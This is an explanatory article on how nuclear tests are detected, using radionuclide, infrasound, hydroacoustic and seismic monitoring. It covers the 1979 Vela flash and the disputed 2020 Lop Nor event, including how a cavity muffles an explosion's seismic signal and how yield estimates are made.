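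Researchers are also measuring the background in more places. The CTBTO has two transportable systems in northern Japan, at Horonobe and Mutsu, and in January 2025 it started a third at Fukuoka in the southwest. Lithuania began operating a SAUNA III and three smaller SAUNA QB units at the end of 2024 (Plukiene, 2025, *First results of radioxenon detections of SAUNA III*). When several detectors are fairly close together, analysts can more easily trace a plume to a known plant by comparing when it reaches each one.

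Another possibility is to look for a second noble gas, argon-37, which forms when neutrons from an underground explosion strike calcium in the rock. Inspectors already plan to measure it during on-site inspections. Power reactors complicate xenon detection, but the 2020 study of argon-37 found that, at moderate distances, they would raise argon-37 above its natural level only if an operator accidentally restarted a reactor without its degassing system running. The network's stations do not yet measure argon-37, however, and other man-made sources would need the same scrutiny.

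### When the host country switches off its stations

On 8 August 2019, an explosion at a military test range near Nyonoksa, on Russia's White Sea coast, released radioactive material. Within days, several Russian radionuclide stations stopped sending data to Vienna. Although the accident was not a nuclear test, the interruption showed that a country can cut off data from stations on its own soil when others most want to see it. Until the treaty takes effect, the network depends on the cooperation of the countries that host its stations.

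A gap in the data is suspicious but proves little, because stations also break down. In 2025 the CTBTO made urgent purchases for a group of stations that had failed or were close to failing. The group included radionuclide stations in Russia and China, and Takasaki, which made the most important xenon detections of 2013 and 2016.

Measurements in neighbouring countries can make up for some of the missing data, because a government cannot stop the wind from carrying gas across its border. But the distance delays detection and makes it less sensitive, and xenon-135 may have decayed away before the plume crosses the border. North Korea has never hosted a station, so every measurement of gas from its tests has come from outside the country. In 2006 the clearest measurement came from a sampler that was not part of the network, which the Swedish team had positioned using the weather forecast.

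## Explosions in the air, at sea and in space: low-frequency sound and flashes of light

In 1947, before the United States had any routine way to collect bomb debris, its military tried to pick up the sound of Soviet tests with microphones on balloons. The geophysicist Maurice Ewing, who had discovered the ocean's SOFAR channel, proposed the project, called Mogul. He expected a similar layer in the upper air to carry the sound of a nuclear explosion. Long strings of balloons lifted the microphones over New Mexico. Wreckage from one string probably started the story of a crashed alien spacecraft at Roswell.

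The balloons drifted with the wind and rarely stayed at the right height. They were also unnecessary, because much of the sound in the upper air bends back down to the ground, where microphones can stay in one place. The Air Force switched to ground stations, including the two that picked up the Soviet test of 1949.

### How infrasound travels

An explosion in the open air pushes the surrounding air outward, and the air then swings back. A distant instrument records this as a rise in pressure followed by a fall below normal. The swing takes longer for a larger explosion, so analysts can estimate the explosion's energy from the wave's period as well as its strength.

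The distance that the sound covers depends mainly on temperature and wind. In still air, the speed of sound is roughly:

c = 20 √T

Here c is the speed of sound in metres per second and T is the temperature in kelvins (degrees Celsius plus 273). Near the ground, at 15 °C, sound travels at about 340 metres per second. At a height of 15 kilometres, where the temperature is around −56 °C, it travels at about 295. Higher up, ozone absorbs sunlight and warms the air, and by 50 kilometres the speed has risen to about 330.

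Sound bends toward air in which it travels more slowly. A wave that leaves the ground at a shallow angle curves upward, and comes back down only if it reaches a layer where it travels faster than it did at the surface. In still air, sound at 50 kilometres travels at 330 metres per second, which is slightly too slow to turn the wave back. But if the wind there blows at 40 metres per second, a wave moving with it travels at 370 and returns toward the ground. A wave moving against the wind travels at only 290 and keeps rising until it is above 100 kilometres, where the air is hot enough to turn it back but so thin that it absorbs much of the sound.

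In middle latitudes, the winds at 50 kilometres generally blow toward the east in winter and toward the west in summer, so a station east of an explosion may record it easily in winter but miss an identical one in summer.

Wind near the ground is also a problem, because gusts can change the pressure at a sensor more than a distant explosion does. Engineers therefore put stations in forests where they can, and connect each sensor to pipes with many openings spread over tens of metres. Infrasound reaches all the openings almost at once, while the pressure changes from gusts differ between openings and partly cancel.

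Each infrasound station in the treaty's network, the IMS, has several sensors, usually a kilometre or more apart. A wave reaches two sensors at slightly different times, and the delay t depends on its direction:

t = (d/c) cos θ

Here d is the distance between the sensors and θ is the angle between the wave's path and the line joining them. If the sensors are 2 kilometres apart and the delay is 2.9 seconds, θ is about 60 degrees. The wave could have come from either side of the line, so the station needs at least a third sensor to determine which side. Bearings from two stations cross at the source, but side winds can shift a bearing by several degrees. At 3,000 kilometres, an error of 5 degrees moves the estimated position by about 260 kilometres.

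The meteor that broke up over Chelyabinsk in Russia on 15 February 2013 released about 500 kilotons of energy, far more than most nuclear tests. About 20 IMS infrasound stations recorded it, including one in Antarctica some 15,000 kilometres away. At 300 metres per second, sound takes about 14 hours to travel that far, so infrasound gives a much later warning than ground waves do.

Smaller meteors are harder to tell from a small nuclear test. On 18 September 2020 one broke up over the western Pacific, and infrasound sensors in Hawaii recorded it, according to SpaceRef's *Exoatmospheric Detection Of A Meter-sized Earth Impactor*. Its estimated mass of 23,000 kilograms and speed of 11.7 kilometres per second give a kinetic energy (½mv²) of 1.6 × 10¹² joules, or nearly 0.4 kilotons. There was plenty of other evidence in this case, because US government sensors and a lightning detector on a weather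 satellite had recorded the flash, and a telescope had photographed the object ten minutes before it hit the atmosphere.

### The ocean's sound channel

The SOFAR channel allows the IMS to cover the seas with only 11 stations. Sound travels faster in warmer water and at higher pressure. It slows with depth as the water gets colder, then speeds up again where the temperature hardly changes but the pressure keeps rising. Sound is usually slowest between 700 and 1,300 metres down. It bends toward this depth from above and below, so it can cross an ocean without touching the surface or the seabed, which would weaken it.

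Sound in this channel also spreads out in only two dimensions. Between 1 kilometre and 10,000 kilometres from the source, this spreading reduces its intensity by a factor of 10,000, compared with 100 million in three dimensions. An IMS station off Chile detected charges equivalent to just 34 kilograms of TNT that went off at a depth of 60 metres near Japan, 16,300 kilometres away (cited in De Geer and Wright, 2018, *The 22 September 1979 Vela Incident*).

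Six of the 11 stations use hydrophones, which float near the middle of the channel on lines anchored to the seabed. All but one of these stations have two groups of three hydrophones, according to the CTBTO's *Hydroacoustic Supplier Event 2026* (2026). The hydrophones in a group are 2 kilometres apart, so analysts can work out a sound's direction from the delays between its arrivals, as they do with infrasound. The other five stations use seismometers on islands. When sound from the channel hits the underwater slope of an island, some of it continues through the rock as a ground wave. The seismometers are much easier to maintain than hydrophones but less sensitive to underwater sound.

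According to Lawrence's *The CTBTO Hydroacoustic Network at 25 years*, the treaty's negotiators considered a network that would only help to identify events, but chose one that could also locate them in every ocean except the Arctic. The network has only 11 stations, so there is little redundancy. In March 2014, a rebuilt station off Chile began sending data again, but that same month the cable broke at HA08, the Diego Garcia station. The network was therefore still incomplete when the CTBTO certified the last station in June 2017.

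The break was 189 kilometres from shore and more than 1.5 kilometres down. A ship hooked the cable on the far side of the break, cut it and lifted the end on board. Technicians tested the hydrophones and found that they still worked after 12 years without power. The crew then recovered the shoreward end and spliced in new cable, and data reached Vienna on 17 June 2026. The CTBTO says the repair restored coverage of the northern and western Indian Ocean for less than a full rebuild would have cost. More repairs are likely, because half of the hydrophone stations are at least 20 years old.

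### The double flash

A nuclear explosion in the lower atmosphere gives off two pulses of light. Wright and De Geer (2017) explain why in *The 22 September 1979 Vela Incident*, the first part of the same study. X-rays from the bomb heat the surrounding air into a fireball, which grows and brightens. A shock wave then spreads outward, and the glowing air at its front hides the hotter air inside. The light fades as the front expands and cools. Eventually the front becomes transparent and light from the hot interior escapes, producing the second pulse. This lasts about 100 times as long as the first and contains 99 percent of the light energy.

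No known natural process in the atmosphere produces both pulses with the right timing, although lightning can be as abrupt as the first pulse and other natural events can be as bright. The timing can also be used to estimate yield, because a larger fireball takes longer to go through these stages.

The United States launched its Vela satellites between 1963 and 1970 to look for nuclear explosions above ground. The later ones carried two Earth-facing light sensors called bhangmeters, one more sensitive than the other. American early-warning and GPS satellites have since taken over the work.

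### The Vela flash of 22 September 1979

At 00:53 Greenwich time on 22 September 1979, both bhangmeters on Vela 6911 recorded a double flash. The light was dimmest after about 5 milliseconds and peaked again after 53, which suggested an explosion of 1 to 2 kilotons. But the signal was too weak to trigger the sensor that would have located its source, so it could have been anywhere in an area several thousand kilometres across, in the South Atlantic or the southern Indian Ocean. No other satellite recorded the flash, perhaps because it was outside their view or blocked by cloud.

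President Jimmy Carter wrote in his diary that day that the cause was "either South Africa, Israel using a ship at sea, or nothing" (quoted in Burr and Cohen, 2016, *New Evidence on 22 September 1979 Vela Event*). The CIA consulted three scientists, who found the signal consistent with a nuclear explosion but noted that the sensors' readings agreed less well than usual, according to a memorandum from the National Security Archive. One of them, Richard Garwin, a physicist who had helped to design the hydrogen bomb, would have bet two to one on an explosion.

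Frank Press, Carter's science adviser, then appointed a panel of eight scientists, including Garwin, under Jack Ruina of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. One member later said the panel first put the odds at four to one in favour of an explosion, but ended at four to one against.

The panel's main objection concerned the second pulse. Light from a distant source reaches both bhangmeters equally, so each reading on one should always match a particular reading on the other. If they show 20 and 10 at one moment, the second should show 10 whenever the first shows 20. The first pulse passed this test and matched the records of 12 earlier explosions. In the second pulse, the more sensitive bhangmeter read too high compared with the other. A source close to the satellite could explain this, because the sensors were 30 centimetres apart and would have had different views of it.

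The Vela satellites had also recorded about a hundred unexplained flashes, nicknamed the zoo. The panel suggested that the signal was another of these, perhaps sunlight reflecting off debris after a tiny meteoroid hit the satellite.

Wright and De Geer think the fault lay in the satellite's electronics. These normally subtracted the background light from the Earth, but stopped once a flash triggered the sensors. As the satellite turned, the changing background then added to the signal. In earlier records this effect usually began after about 100 milliseconds, and the panel had cut off its comparison records at that point. In tests after the 1979 flash, it sometimes began after 10 to 20 milliseconds, and once after only 2. An early start could have distorted the second pulse. The panel had considered background light and thought it an unlikely cause.

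Because of a memory fault, Vela 6911 lost the later part of every signal from July 1972 to March 1978. In the seven years before the flash, it had not recorded a complete signal on both sensors from any confirmed explosion, so no recent record could settle the matter.

The meteoroid theory also has problems. Solar panels covered 24 of the satellite's 26 sides, but only a hit on one of the six next to the sensors could have sent debris promptly into view. Most debris from such a hit would have flown straight out from the solar panel, away from the sensors' field of view. The review panel also never worked out in detail how debris could produce two smooth pulses with the right timing.

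However, one of Wright and De Geer's statistical arguments fails. They estimate a probability of 0.017 that a zoo event would be about as bright as the 1979 signal and last more than 100 milliseconds, and conclude that this should happen once in 5,000 events. But 0.017 is about 1 in 59, so a zoo of 83 events should contain one or two. Their better argument is that no known zoo event had a first pulse like that of a nuclear explosion. Even so, nobody has shown that the background light was abnormal on 22 September.

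### Sound from the south

The Naval Research Laboratory searched hydrophone recordings for the sound of an explosion. Three hydrophones near Ascension Island, in the Atlantic, had recorded a signal at 02:43, 110 minutes after the flash. It came from the south-southwest, and its spread in time suggested that it had travelled about 10,000 kilometres. At 1.5 kilometres per second, sound would take about 111 minutes to cover that distance, which places the source within about a minute of the flash. The agreement is this close partly by luck, because an error of only 500 kilometres in the path would change the estimated time by more than five minutes.

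The laboratory concluded that the explosion had happened near the Prince Edward Islands, a South African territory in the southern Indian Ocean. The islands lie southeast of Ascension, so the signal must have bounced off something on the way. De Geer and Wright suggest it bounced off an undersea ridge near the South Sandwich Islands. A weaker signal apparently arrived earlier by the direct route, where an undersea mountain may have blocked much of the sound.

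The White House panel and the laboratory described the evidence so differently that they may have been looking at different stations or signals. The panel called the signals weak and counted 176 above the background in 156 hours. At that rate, any given ten-minute window would have about a 17 percent chance of containing at least one. The laboratory said its signal was about 300 times as strong as the noise and that it had found no other like it in the 30 days before or after. By that count, the odds against a chance match in a ten-minute window would be thousands to one. The rarity would mean much less if the laboratory had chosen its criteria after seeing the signal.

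The signal was also stronger than one from a 35 to 40 kiloton French test at a similar distance, which is surprising for an explosion of 1 or 2 kilotons. The laboratory argued that the French bomb had exploded hundreds of metres up, so much less of its energy would have entered the water.

Outsiders could not check any of this, because the laboratory's 300-page report was still secret when *Revisiting the 1979 VELA Mystery* (Cohen and Burr) described a 2019 conference of former officials and scientists. The laboratory finished the report on 30 June 1980, five weeks after the panel's own. In *More from a Ruina-panel Member*, Garwin (2019) wished the panel had had it, but warned that such an analysis needs detailed checking. He had served on a committee that overturned an acoustic analysis of President John F. Kennedy's assassination, after finding that the police recording did not contain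 the gunshots.

### Iodine in sheep

Fresh fission products would have been the best proof, but American aircraft found none. They took several days to set out, which John Deutch, then a senior official in the Energy Department, later called "chillingly bad". A report of fallout in New Zealand's rain turned out to be a false alarm.

The only radioactive evidence came from sheep thyroid glands, which concentrate iodine. Lester Van Middlesworth, a scientist in Tennessee, had long tested glands from a Melbourne slaughterhouse for iodine-131, a fission product with a half-life of eight days. Samples from October and November 1979 seemed to contain a little. A weather study found that a cloud from the Prince Edward Islands could have reached southeastern Australia on 26 September, when rain fell on the pastures there.

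Only about 1 percent of any iodine from 22 September would have remained by the first measurement, on 12 November. Van Middlesworth at first thought he had found none, but changed his mind when he measured the glands again in February 1980 and the signal had faded. He and two other specialists initially put the signal at six, five and one standard deviations above background. They eventually agreed on 3.1, which random variation alone would produce about once in 1,000 measurements.

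No other laboratory in the Southern Hemisphere confirmed the finding. De Geer and Wright argue that the cloud would have been too thin for air filters in Australia and New Zealand to detect, and they reject medical and other civilian sources as explanations for the finding. They also report that a panel member, Wolfgang Panofsky, dismissed the measurements because he mistook an unshielded alarm in the laboratory for the detector Van Middlesworth had used.

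### One strong signal and several weak ones

With only one strong signal, officials searched every record they could find for something to support it. A radio telescope in Puerto Rico, for example, had detected a ripple in the upper atmosphere that had a 1 in 50 chance of being a coincidence. But if analysts search 20 independent sets of records, each with a 1 in 50 chance of an innocent match, they have about a one in three chance of finding at least one such match. Garwin complained that a Defense Intelligence Agency official had counted random data as support for an explosion whatever it showed. The Naval Research Laboratory also rejected the ripple as evidence.

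The sound and the iodine deserve more weight because both match the time and region of the flash. The published evidence makes a test more likely than not, but the case relies heavily on a secret sound analysis and a faint trace of iodine, and the specialists never agreed. The CIA put the probability of a test at more than 90 percent, while Richard Muller, a member of the panel, still thought in 2019 that it was "as close to zero as it gets".

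Politics made the panel's verdict harder to trust. Proof of an Israeli test could have forced Carter to consider sanctions only six months after the peace treaty between Israel and Egypt. Jack Varona, a senior official at the Defense Intelligence Agency, called the panel's report a "whitewash". Muller and Garwin firmly denied any pressure. John Despres, a former CIA official, thought no pressure was needed because the evidence fell well short of what the government would have required before acting.

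Proof of an explosion would not have shown who was responsible. Despres doubted that South Africa had enough enriched uranium for a test and suspected that Israel had carried one out with South African help. Neither government has confirmed a test, and American eavesdroppers found no messages about one.

In *Possible South Atlantic Nuclear Explosion*, Press (1980) told the CIA's director that if the satellite had failed, it had at least "failed safe" by raising a false alarm rather than missing a test. He wanted agencies to keep their detection thresholds low enough to produce occasional false alarms, and to improve monitoring in the Southern Hemisphere.

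The IMS now has hydrophones near the Crozet Islands, about 1,000 kilometres east of the Prince Edward Islands. Sound from a similar explosion would reach them in about 12 minutes, and every member state could examine the recording.

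## Judging small or muffled explosions: the disputed event of 22 June 2020

The test-ban treaty covers every nuclear explosion, however small, but the IMS cannot identify the smallest ones. Floyd (2026), in *Statement by Robert Floyd, Executive Secretary of the CTBTO*, put the network's detection threshold at about 500 tonnes of TNT, or roughly 3 percent of the Hiroshima bomb's yield. He issued the statement on 6 February 2026, the day an American official accused China of secretly testing a nuclear weapon on 22 June 2020. Seismometers did record an event on the date of the alleged test, but it was far below the 500-tonne level, and outside seismologists still cannot say what it was.

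### A threshold that varies from place to place

In his statement, Floyd gave 500 tonnes as the smallest test the network could detect. On 17 February the CTBTO (2026) instead described that figure as the level above which the network could identify events consistent with a nuclear test. The later wording is more accurate, because the network detects many smaller explosions that analysts cannot distinguish from earthquakes.

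The figure is also a rough global value. Seismic waves weaken with distance, and high-frequency waves, which are best for detecting small events, weaken fastest. A sensitive array 700 kilometres from a test site can therefore record events that stations 2,000 kilometres away would miss. Kitov notes that the completed network should have at least three primary stations within 20 degrees, or about 2,200 kilometres, of any point on the continents. Local noise and the rock along the path also affect what a station can detect.

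Around Lop Nor, China's test site, the CTBTO's bulletin appears to be complete only down to about magnitude 4.0, which corresponds to an explosion of about 250 tonnes by the hard-rock formula for Semipalatinsk. The CTBTO's magnitudes for North Korea's tests were 0.2 units lower than the American ones, and if the same is true at Lop Nor, the figure is closer to 460 tonnes. A fair estimate of the smallest explosion that routine analysis can reliably detect there is therefore 500 tonnes.

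At old test sites, analysts can detect smaller explosions by matching new signals against records of past ones. *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations* (Liang, 2026) quotes a 2020 report in which Anna Péczeli and Bruce Goodwin of the Lawrence Livermore weapons laboratory wrote that this might let the network detect underground explosions of a few tonnes or less. But detecting an explosion that small would not show that it was nuclear.

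### How a cavity muffles an explosion

A bomb packed tightly in rock crushes the rock around it and pushes it permanently outward, which sends out strong seismic waves. If the same bomb goes off in a large open cavity, the hot gas expands before it presses on the walls, so the pressure on the rock is much lower. If it is low enough, the walls flex and spring back instead of breaking. More of the energy stays in the cavity as heat and less becomes seismic waves, an effect seismologists call decoupling.

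The decoupling factor measures how much an explosion is muffled. It is the real yield divided by the yield of an ordinary buried explosion that would produce the same seismic waves. With a factor of 20, a muffled 100-tonne explosion produces the same waves as an ordinary 5-tonne one.

The United States tested the idea in a salt dome near Hattiesburg, Mississippi. An ordinary nuclear explosion called Salmon left a cavity there in 1964, and two years later the United States set off a smaller explosion, Sterling, inside it. The largest reduction in seismic signal on record, by a factor of 70, was in a salt dome, according to the National Research Council's 2012 study, which Liang cites. The Council expected a factor of 20 to 40 in other kinds of rock.

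The Soviet Union ran similar experiments in the salt at Azgir, in western Kazakhstan. Kitov writes that the cavity hid one of these explosions, Azgir-3-2, from seismologists outside the country. Seismic networks have improved a great deal since then, so the same explosion might be detected today. The shape of the cavity also matters. In experiments with chemical explosives, long, tunnel-like cavities weakened the seismic signal by a factor of only about 5 to 10.

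Decoupling weakens the seismic signal but does not remove the other evidence. Kitov notes that vaporised material can still seep to the surface through cracks in hard rock, where radiation detectors may pick it up. The National Research Council also thought that uncertainty about how well a cavity would muffle an explosion would be a serious technical problem. If a state overestimated the muffling, its secret test could be detected and listed in the CTBTO's bulletin.

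### The accusation and the denial

American officials had voiced suspicions about Lop Nor since 2019, when the State Department reported that China had "probably" carried out several weapon-related tests or experiments the year before. They did not then say that China had broken its commitments. On 6 February 2026, Thomas DiNanno, an under secretary of state, told the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva that China had conducted nuclear explosive tests, including one on 22 June 2020, and had used decoupling to conceal them. He also said that China was preparing for tests with yields in the hundreds of tonnes. According to Liang, this was the first time the United States had directly accused China of violating its obligations under the treaty.

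Floyd replied that the IMS had detected no event consistent with a nuclear test at that time, and that later, more detailed analysis had not changed this. On 11 February, China's ambassador in Vienna, Li Song, said that Floyd's statement "fully demonstrates" that the accusation was groundless (Ministry of Foreign Affairs of China, *China’s Permanent Representative to the UN and Other International Organizations in Vienna*, 2026). The statement did not demonstrate this, because Floyd had also said that the network could detect nuclear tests only down to about 500 tonnes, and the Americans were alleging a test that China had deliberately muffled.

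Christopher Yeaw, an assistant secretary of state, gave the first details on 17 February at the Hudson Institute, a think tank in Washington. He said that a station in Kazakhstan had recorded a magnitude 2.75 event at Lop Nor, about 720 kilometres away, and that there was "very little possibility" that it was anything but a single explosion. He declined to give a yield or to say whether the government had evidence beyond the seismic readings (Brumfiel, 2026, *U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test*).

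That same day, the CTBTO announced that its network had recorded two very small events, 12 seconds apart, at 09:18 Greenwich time, but said the data alone were not enough to assess their cause with confidence. Osugi (2026), in *Allegations of a Chinese Nuclear Test*, found it unclear why Floyd had not mentioned these events earlier. The two statements are compatible, because an event can be too small to show recognisable characteristics of a nuclear test. But Li had already used the earlier statement as proof of China's innocence, which would have been harder if it had mentioned the signals.

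Yeaw spoke more cautiously in Geneva on 23 February. According to *Nuclear Testing* (Mukhatzhanova and Alvira, 2026), he called the event a "probable explosion" and said its signature was inconsistent with an earthquake or mining.

### What one station can show

The station is Makanchi (PS23), a primary seismic station of the IMS. NORSAR, the Norwegian seismology institute, also detected the signal and published its analysis on 19 February. The P waves were strong compared with the S waves, as they tend to be for explosions. But NORSAR cautioned that earthquakes can produce the same pattern, especially when only one good station has recorded them, and concluded that it could neither confirm nor refute a test. Ben Dando, who heads NORSAR's work on seismology and verification, told Brumfiel that the signal was also weak.

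The balance of P and S waves varies with direction and path, so an earthquake can look like an explosion at a single station. With ten stations around the source, analysts would notice that the balance differed from station to station.

Yeaw said that the United States had compared the event with past explosions and earthquakes. This is the right approach, but the known explosions at Lop Nor were far larger. *A Nuclear Test in China, Maybe* (Dengler, 2026) gives magnitudes between 4.9 and 6.5 for the documented Chinese tests of 1990 to 1996. Even the smallest produced waves more than 100 times as strong as those of the 2020 event. Nobody outside China has a record of a confirmed nuclear explosion of magnitude 2.75 at Lop Nor to compare it with.

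The location is just as uncertain. A single array can estimate an event's direction, and can use the delay between the P and S waves to estimate its distance. At 720 kilometres, an error of 5 degrees in direction moves the estimated position by about 60 kilometres. NORSAR said it could not tightly constrain the location. Osugi puts the CTBTO's two approximate positions more than 100 kilometres from the test site, though with so little data the true positions could be some distance from these estimates.

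It is also unclear why there were two events 12 seconds apart. An underground explosion can leave a cavity that soon collapses and causes a second jolt, but small earthquakes also come in pairs, according to Science's *Allegations of a Chinese nuclear blast may reignite weapons testing* (2026). The CTBTO's published coordinates for the two events are about 59 kilometres apart. If they are even roughly right, an explosion and the collapse of its cavity could not have caused both. The seismologist Steven Gibbons examined the record released by the American government and found a signal from a similar direction about ten seconds before the one labelled as the explosion, according to Lawyers, Guns & Money's *That Alleged Chinese Nuclear Test*. A collapse cannot come before the explosion that causes it, so if the label is correct, the earlier signal must have had some other cause.

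According to the Star Tribune, Yeaw also argued that the signals indicated a "single fire" explosion, which is not typical of mining. An ordinary mine blast sets off a sequence of small charges, so a single explosion would count against one, but it would not rule out a single chemical charge. Christopher Wright, who studied the 1979 Vela flash with De Geer, told Science that a chemical explosion of "only a few to several tons" could have produced the shaking.

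### Looking for other evidence

In *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China's Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur*, Rodgers and Bermudez compared commercial satellite images of the site's northern tunnel area from 26 March and 25 June 2020, three days after the alleged test. They saw no significant change. This is weak evidence against a test, because a small explosion deep in a tunnel might leave no mark on the surface, and China could have used another part of the site.

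Rodgers and Bermudez also searched public earthquake catalogues and found nothing at Lop Nor that day. The US Geological Survey listed a magnitude 4.1 event about 200 kilometres away at 6:38 p.m. local time (10:38 Greenwich time), 80 minutes after the disputed one. This matches the only event Kitov found in the CTBTO's bulletin for the region that day. Neither Kitov nor Rodgers and Bermudez think it was a test.

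Kitov then searched the IMS data again with waveform cross-correlation, which finds weak signals by their resemblance to earlier ones. The search covered 21 to 23 June because news reports did not make clear whether the date was in local or universal time. Using 76 earlier events as templates, Kitov found 30 possible events, 12 of them on 22 June. Twenty of the 30 fell between 6 a.m. and 3 p.m., which suggested to Kitov that most came from mining and other industry.

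Kitov did not single out any event at 09:18, but this is only weak evidence against a test. The templates came from the CTBTO's bulletin, and the bulletin events that Kitov mapped date from 2003 or later, after China's last declared test in 1996, so none of the templates was a known nuclear explosion. An analyst would also have to check the automatic results before the CTBTO could accept any of them.

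The search is more useful as a measure of how often small events occur in the region. It found about ten possible events a day across roughly 580,000 square kilometres, an average of about one a week within 50 kilometres of any given point. The events cluster around known mines and faults, so the rate near the test tunnels may be much lower. Even so, if American analysts had looked through months of records for something suspicious near Lop Nor, they would probably have found small events that had nothing to do with the test site. The signal would be much stronger evidence if other intelligence had already pointed to 22 June.

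The United States may have such intelligence. Science lists possibilities such as pictures of a containment vessel before it was installed, intercepted conversations between Chinese weapons scientists, and radioactive gas collected by American aircraft. Officials have not said whether they have any of this for the 2020 event, and Osugi notes that nobody has announced a detection of radioactive debris. According to UNITED24 Media's *Is China Quietly Testing Nuclear Weapons Despite the Global Ban*, The Washington Post reported in March 2026 that American intelligence agencies believed China had conducted a series of very small tests in recent years. Outsiders cannot judge how good the agencies' evidence is.

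Science reports that satellite images of Lop Nor, China's nuclear test site, show three new tunnels and tall rigs for drilling shafts. Renny Babiarz, an imagery analyst, thinks two of the shafts are "most likely" for tests that produce a nuclear yield. But the United States also works in its old test tunnels, where it sets off small amounts of explosive around plutonium without starting a self-sustaining chain reaction. The treaty allows such experiments, and preparations for them can look much like preparations for a banned test in satellite images.

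The best seismic evidence is probably in China. Paul Richards, a geophysicist at Columbia University, told Science that the China Earthquake Administration's large network must have recorded the event, and suggested encouraging China to release the data. Data from a Chinese network helped in a similar dispute over a possible North Korean test on 12 May 2010, one day after the date De Geer had proposed from radioactive traces. *Reexamination confirming additional seismic evidence* used these data to place the event within 2 kilometres of North Korea's 2009 test and classify it as a small explosion. The data could not show that the explosion was nuclear, but they narrowed the possibilities far more than a single station has for Lop Nor.

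China has been less open about its own territory. It has restricted the flow of data from its IMS stations, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *How China uses the Non-Aligned Movement to avoid nuclear accountability* (2026). Yeaw said that China had also refused to allow seismic stations as close to Lop Nor as those the United States permits near its Nevada test site. Refusing data does not prove that China conducted a test, but it means China has offered only a denial when it could perhaps have offered evidence.

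### From magnitude 2.75 to a yield

The Semipalatinsk formula gives the yield of an ordinary buried explosion in hard rock:

Y = 10^((2.75 − 4.45)/0.75) ≈ 0.0054 kilotons, or about 5 tonnes

If China set off the explosion in a cavity, the real yield would be this figure multiplied by the decoupling factor. The table also includes results from the formula for North Korea's test site, to show how much the yield estimate depends on the formula.

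| Decoupling factor | Basis for the factor | Yield, Semipalatinsk formula (tonnes) | Yield, North Korean formula (tonnes) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | No cavity | 5 | 29 |
| 5 | Tunnel-like cavity, low value | 27 | 150 |
| 10 | Tunnel-like cavity, high value | 54 | 290 |
| 20 | Cavity in rock other than salt, low value | 110 | 590 |
| 40 | Cavity in rock other than salt, high value | 220 | 1,200 |
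| 70 | Largest reduction on record, in salt | 380 | 2,100 |

All these figures depend on the event being an explosion of magnitude 2.75. They also depend on the formulas holding for very small explosions, although seismologists fitted them to much larger ones. The two formulas give similar yields near magnitude 6 but diverge as events get smaller. The yields differ by a factor of about 2.3 at magnitude 4.45, which corresponds to 1 kiloton in the Semipalatinsk formula, and by a factor of more than five at magnitude 2.75.

 

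Published yield estimates also vary. Osugi reports that NORSAR gave a range of 3 to 15 tonnes, while Dando told Brumfiel that the event would correspond to perhaps tens of tonnes without a cavity, and to hundreds of tonnes or even a kiloton with one.

The magnitude itself depends on how seismologists measure it. NORSAR's *The seismic event on Novaya Zemlya 13 June 1995* (1996) reports that a small event at Russia's Arctic test site on 31 December 1992 also had a magnitude of 2.75, based on waves of 2 to 4 cycles per second. Using waves of 8 to 16 cycles per second gave a magnitude 0.59 units higher. In the Semipalatinsk formula, that difference multiplies the estimated yield by six.

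The higher decoupling factors are also doubtful for Lop Nor. Rodgers and Bermudez consider the site suitable for decoupling because it is in a salt lake area, but Liang notes that China's past tests there were in granite or other rock. If a test in 2020 was also in such rock, the factor of 70 does not apply. A test of several hundred tonnes would then be hard to reconcile with the signal under the Semipalatinsk formula, but still possible under the North Korean one.

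### Earlier doubts about Novaya Zemlya

On 16 August 1997 seismometers recorded an event of about magnitude 3.5 near Novaya Zemlya, the Russian test site. American officials suspected a nuclear test, partly because there had been activity at the site that month. Seismologists then located the event under the Kara Sea, roughly 130 kilometres from the test site, and found a smaller event a few hours later that looked like an aftershock. That autumn, a CIA panel of outside experts concluded that the first event was not a nuclear explosion.

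The 1997 case resembles the 2020 dispute because in both, activity at a test site made a small nearby event look suspicious. But the 1997 case was much easier to resolve, because the event's waves were more than five times as strong and several stations recorded them well enough to show that the source was at sea.

NORSAR's report on the event of 13 June 1995 shows how much a few extra stations can improve a location estimate. The first estimate put this magnitude 3.4 event at sea, about 100 kilometres west of Novaya Zemlya, but was so uncertain that the event could have been on land. One of the best-placed arrays, in northern Norway, had a faulty clock, so the international data centre could not use its records. NORSAR then obtained data from Russian stations under a cooperation agreement and moved the estimate to the coast of the northern islands, at least 100 kilometres from the test site.

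Its cause was harder to establish. The S waves were stronger relative to the P waves than in two confirmed nuclear tests, which suggested that the event was not an explosion. But those tests had been two to three magnitude units larger, and NORSAR did not know how much the ratio normally varied or changed with size. When surface-wave and body-wave magnitudes were compared, the event fell between the earthquakes and the explosions. NORSAR concluded that even in this well-studied region, seismologists could not easily classify an event of about magnitude 3.5. The 2020 event was even smaller, and no Chinese station has supplied the missing data.

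### Who decides, and what inspectors could do

The CTBTO supplies data, and each state judges for itself whether an event was a nuclear test. The treaty's negotiators knew that seismic data would sometimes be inconclusive. Floyd (2026), in *Statement from Dr. Robert Floyd*, told diplomats in Geneva that the IMS "was never meant to stand alone". The treaty also provides for consultations between states, voluntary measures to build confidence, and on-site inspections, but the formal procedures cannot begin until the treaty enters into force.

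Under one of the voluntary measures, states report chemical explosions of 300 tonnes or more. Osugi suggests this might prevent suspicions like those over Lop Nor. Reporting could help if the event was a mine blast, since one of magnitude 2.75 could easily use several hundred tonnes of explosives, but not if it was a single charge of 5 tonnes, which is below the reporting threshold.

An on-site inspection would be far more informative. Any member state could request one, but at least 30 of the 51 members of the CTBTO's Executive Council would have to vote for it, so a state with many allies on the council might be able to block it. If the request were approved, inspectors would have to reach the country within six days of the request, while short-lived radioactive gases could still be present.

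The treaty limits an inspection area to 1,000 square kilometres, with no two points more than 50 kilometres apart. The CTBTO's two approximate positions for the 2020 event are too far apart to fit in one such area, and the test site is even farther away. A government requesting an inspection would therefore have had to choose one place, and could have chosen the wrong one.

Inspectors could look for a hidden cavity by measuring small changes in gravity and in how well the ground conducts electricity, according to Science. They could also send artificial vibrations into the ground and record how these travel. A cavity from 2020 might still be there, but any radioactive xenon has long since decayed. Inspectors would probably have to drill for longer-lived debris to prove that an explosion there had been nuclear.

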